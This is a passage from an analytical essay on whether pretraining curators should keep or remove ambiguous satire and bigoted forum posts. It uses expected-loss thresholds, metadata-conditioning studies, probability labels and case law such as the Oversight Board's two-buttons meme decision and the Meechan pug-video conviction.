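| Hostile forum, with mock citation | 13% | 0.52 | 0.87 | Keep | rises above 6.7 |
| Hostile forum | 60% | 2.40 | 0.40 | Remove | falls below 0.67 |

Almost any reasonable view of how bad each mistake is leads to the same choices at 2% and 60%. The choice at 13% depends more on that view, because a curator who thought keeping a sincere demand was seven times as bad as losing a joke would remove that post.

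The rule can also be used to measure how much it helps to know the venue. Suppose there are 200 copies of the plain post, half from each forum, and that each joke removed counts as a loss of 1 and each sincere post kept as a loss of 4. A curator who has only the words must give every copy a 31% chance of being sincere and remove them all, including 138 jokes, for a loss of 138. If the curator also knows the forums, they can keep the posts from the joking one, two of which are sincere, and remove those from the hostile one, 40 of which are jokes. The loss is then 8 + 40 = 48, about a third as much.

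### How the choice depends on what models learn

So far the rule has assumed that a model can train on a joke without any harm. Let J be the cost of keeping a text whose author was not sincere. The threshold then becomes

(R − J) / (R − J + K)

and once J reaches R, removal is better whatever p is.

If models absorb what a text states regardless of its author's stance, J equals K and estimating p is a waste of effort. The curator should instead look at the topic and ask whether a model might pick up the literal claim. This view has some support, since Slocum and colleagues found that models learned plausible false claims even from documents labelled as false.

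If models track stance, J is close to zero, and K may be small too, because a model can learn that bigots write such things without adopting their views. Stripping out the forum's name and the replies would do the most harm, because the model needs them to tell jokers from believers. Removing the sincere posts might also do harm. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, models became steadily better at recognising toxic text as the share of 4chan text rose from 0% to 25%, with clean text held constant. A moderate share also improved their scores on a general knowledge test. This is evidence for keeping forum text in general rather than mockery in particular.

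If the mocking tone is what transfers, J is above zero even when the author is on the right side. Setting J at 0.5 lowers the threshold from 20% to 11%, so the curator would remove the 13% post and keep the 2% post. A doctor's spoof of quack remedies would also be a concern, even though it wouldn't appeal to bigots. The curator would have to limit the amount of deadpan advice in the data and, above all, keep it out of the question-and-answer examples used for fine-tuning.

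### Keeping the source with the text

People judge a text partly by where they found it, but a model in ordinary pretraining sees only the words. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, illustrate this with documents about Apple's Tim Cook, which range from biographies to the joke "Tim doesn't cook anymore". They addressed this by putting the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, at the top of each document for the first 90% of training. The model saw the names but was not trained to predict them. They left the names out for the last 10%, because a model that had always seen them did badly when they were missing.

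A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens did as well on ten standard tests as one trained normally on 240 billion. The model also produced less toxic text when the researchers put Wikipedia's domain before its output, and scored between 0.6 and 2.9 points lower on four question-answering tests when they used 4chan's. It had evidently learned to associate each site with a way of writing, which it would need to do to confine a forum's voice to the forum. Gao and colleagues did not test whether naming sites in training stops a model from endorsing their claims when no site is named.

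A domain name is too coarse a label for forums. 4chan's boards share a domain, so posts about anime and posts from /pol/ would carry the same label unless it included the later part of the address, which names the board. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that the domain and the rest of the address each helped, but neither worked as well alone as the full address. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model trained with full addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained normally on 100 billion, whereas quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. Developers therefore have a reason to keep full addresses even if they don't care about irony.

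The unlabelled final stage is a problem for ambiguous posts, since a copy of the left-hander gag there would have no forum label. A developer could leave such posts out of that stage. Author information is harder to keep. Swift's name can go at the top of his essay, but naming a private person beside an old joke raises privacy concerns, and many anonymous boards have no names to record. Gao and colleagues ran tests with scrambled addresses and concluded that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. If so, a meaningless code for each forum member might work almost as well as a name, though nobody seems to have tried it.

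### Probabilities instead of verdicts

A curator who records only "sincere" or "joke" can't later separate the post with a 2% chance of being sincere from the one with a 13% chance. If a new team sets K to 10, the threshold falls to 9% and the two posts need different treatment. With recorded probabilities, the team can apply the new threshold without relabelling everything.

Software often produces such numbers, which people then discard. Two of the filters that Stranisci and colleagues audited give each sentence a continuous score, which the team converted to yes or no using the filters' default thresholds. One of the guardrail models, Qwen3Guard, has a third label, "controversial", for cases that depend on context or policy. The team counted these cases as unsafe in its main comparisons and reported the three-way results separately. Counting them as unsafe is reasonable for comparing systems,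 but a curator who did the same would remove texts because it was unclear whether they were unsafe.

Curators need to check probability labels, but this requires private evidence, such as leaked chats, that they rarely have. If the labels are accurate, about 13 in every 100 posts labelled 13% likely to be sincere will be sincere. A single probability also doesn't distinguish people who mock bigots from people who have no stance. Separate probabilities for endorsing, condemning and neither would do so. A label on a whole thread also needs a note on whether the probability reflects uncertainty about one author or a mix of sincere and insincere authors.

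### Comments that admit doubt

A comment can also say that the author's intent is unclear. For the left-hander post, an assistant might write, "Some people post this to laugh at bigots and others mean it. I can't tell which this is, but nobody should be driven out of town for being left-handed." This rejects the view without guessing whether the author holds it. Minder and colleagues similarly instructed their generator to note a conflict between values instead of resolving it artificially.

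In the smaller models tested, third-person comments left scores on the constitution test close to those of the unmodified model, while first-person reflections raised them. A neutral editorial note such as "this may be satire" could therefore do less to improve the assistant's values than a reaction in its own voice.

Whether a comment is worth adding depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose that adding one carries a loss of 0.1 and halves the harm of a sincere post. The expected loss is then 0.1 + 2p, compared with 4p for keeping the post unmarked and 1 − p for removing it. Commenting is the best choice when p is between 5% and 30%, which includes the 13% post but not the other two. If the comment prevents only a tenth of the harm, it isn't the best choice at any value of p. The experiments with openly labelled falsehoods suggest that a comment might prevent very little harm when the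 claim is plausible.

### Three kinds of text

The treatments suit different texts.

| Treatment | Satire with a known source | Anonymous forum thread | Fiction in a character's voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep with its source | Usually best, since the source makes sincerity unlikely | Reasonable if most posters are joking and the thread is whole | Usually best, in long passages |
| Remove | Loses the mockery and prevents little harm | Reasonable if many posters are sincere | Loses the literature |
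| Rewrite | Replaces the satire with a lesson | Gives each poster a stance by guesswork | Adds a moral the author may not have held |
| Comment | Can name the target | Can state the doubt | Can say whose view it is |

For satire, the main difficulty is that copies lose their source, as happened with *The Onion*'s article about eating rocks. Developers already compare documents to remove duplicates, and they could use the same comparison to give each copy the original's label. An explanation in the style of a school lesson could be useful as an additional document, as long as it doesn't replace the satire.

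Forum threads need a dated decision for each board, because boards and their in-jokes change. Rewriting is easiest to defend for a board full of sincere bigotry that also contains facts worth keeping, such as how its members recruit.

In fiction, p has no clear meaning, because a character can sincerely hold a view on which the novelist takes no stance. The practical task is to keep enough text for a model to work out who is thinking. Gao and colleagues started each training sequence at the beginning of a document and discarded some text that didn't fit, because this improved their results. Doing the same with whole novels could discard most of each book. Treating every chapter as a document, with the title and author at the top, would lose less text, and sequences would rarely begin in the middle of a character's thought.

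### Who has to show that it was a joke

Platforms and courts have had to decide who should bear the consequences when a joke is unclear. In December 2020 a Facebook user in the United States posted a meme in which a sweating cartoon character, its face covered by a Turkish flag, hesitates between two red buttons reading "The Armenian Genocide is a lie" and "The Armenians were terrorists that deserved it." Facebook removed it, arguing that the character could be either condemning or embracing the statements.

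The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind the company, reversed this in 2021. In its *“Two buttons” meme* decision, a majority found the user's intent clear. People generally use this meme to expose contradictions, and the majority took the flag to mean that the user was mocking the Turkish government for denying the killings while justifying them. A sarcastic "thinking face" emoji supported this reading. The majority added that satire would lose some of its effect if people had to declare their intent.

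A minority thought that the user might be endorsing the statements. It argued that people whose satire isn't obvious should make their intent explicit, and that satire may be ambiguous but its target must be clear. The two sides therefore disagreed about how likely the user was to be sincere and about who should bear the consequences of any remaining doubt.

Facebook had previously dropped a general exception for humour, saying that it could not define what is funny in a way that worked at its scale. It kept a narrower exception for satire but did not tell users about it, and the Board asked it to publish the rule. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy now allows satire only when it mocks or criticises the offending elements themselves, or when the user attributes them to someone else for that purpose. A joke at left-handers' expense would fail this test however funny it was. In the same policy,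 Meta still warns people who repeat hateful speech to condemn it, "Where intention is unclear, we may remove content." The burden of being clear therefore remains on the poster, although an earlier version went further and required people to indicate their intent clearly.

The mistakes continued after the rule was published. The Oversight Board's *Elon Musk Satire* (2024) concerns an Instagram post whose author wanted to criticise Musk for engaging with extremists. Meta removed the post under its policy on dangerous organisations and restored it only after the Board raised the case.

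A Scottish court gave much less weight to intent. Mark Meechan had posted a video of his girlfriend's pug raising a paw at Nazi slogans, in which he repeated, 23 times, a command about gassing Jews. He said he only wanted to annoy his girlfriend. In April 2018 Sheriff Derek O'Carroll fined him £800 for sending a grossly offensive message over a public network. In his sentencing statement, printed in Scottish Legal News' *Man who uploaded ‘grossly offensive’ Nazi salute video avoids custodial sentence* (2018), the sheriff applied an objective test of whether the video was liable to cause gross offence to Jewish people by the standards of an open and multi-racial society. He also found that Meechan knew of this risk or at least recognised it.

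A joke can fail that test, so Meechan's claim to be joking was "of little assistance", and the sheriff didn't believe it anyway. His girlfriend did not subscribe to the channel, and thousands of people had watched the video before she knew about it. The prosecution had to prove the offence beyond reasonable doubt but did not have to prove that Meechan hated Jews. The UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal (Dearden, 2019, *Count Dankula has ‘incompetent’ application to overturn Nazi pug video conviction rejected*).

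The majority of the Board mainly considered what the author meant, while the sheriff mainly considered what effect the video was liable to have. A curator has reason to follow the Board if they think models track stance, or the sheriff if they think models absorb content regardless of stance.

### Where the comparison fails

Meechan could testify, and Facebook users can appeal. According to Meta's *Adding Context to User Appeals* (2025), users have been able to explain a post in an appeal since 2023, for instance by saying that it was satire, and they submitted more than 7.3 million appeals in February 2024. If a pretraining filter drops someone's post, they will probably never find out, but they also lose much less, because the post stays online and nobody is fined. Proof beyond reasonable doubt would therefore be far too strict a standard for removing a text from a dataset.

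Curators also have much less evidence than the Board, which received 23 public comments and commissioned research on the political background. If a crawler extracted only the words from the two-buttons image, the dataset would contain one sentence denying a genocide and another justifying it. Based on those sentences alone, the minority's suspicion would be the more reasonable view.

The sheriff had to consider how one video would affect Jewish people who saw it, whereas a single post has almost no effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens. So a curator can tolerate individual mistakes but has to worry about systematic errors, such as removing every joke that names a particular minority.

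### Literature, cost and abuse

Critics of removal can fairly object that setting R = 1 gives *A Modest Proposal* the same weight as one more forum post. With R at 10, the threshold rises to 71%, and a curator would keep the text even if its author were probably sincere. Removing one of 138 nearly identical posts does little harm, but removing all of them could leave a model with no examples of people ridiculing that prejudice. Much of this loss may fall on the groups that a filter is meant to protect. The majority in the two-buttons case said that it would be wrong to remove a post supporting Armenians in the name of protecting them.

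The computing needed to write comments is a serious objection to them. Minder and colleagues used about 579 GPU-hours (one graphics processor working for an hour) to score more than a trillion tokens for harm, and about 13,000 to write reflections for 51.4 million documents. Training their 3-billion-parameter model took 6,300 GPU-hours. Training a model a hundred times larger on the same text would take roughly a hundred times as much computing, and the reflections would add only about 2%. Developers could also reduce the computing by commenting only on texts whose chance of sincerity is in the middle range, if a scorer that needs little computing can find them.

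Bigots can abuse an exemption for satire, as Anglin's instructions to sound half-joking suggest. Suppose that posters on the hostile forum can mark a post as satire, and that 90% of jokers and 3% of sincere bigots do so. A marked post then has about a 5% chance of being sincere, compared with 60% for all posts, so a curator should keep the marked posts. If 30% of the bigots learn to use the mark, the chance rises to 33% and the curator should remove the marked posts. If bigots use it as often as jokers do, the mark doesn't help identify sincere posts. A curator can limit the damage by basing the exemption on a publisher's record and its targets, which are harder to fake than a label, and by rechecking the list of exempt sources for each new crawl.
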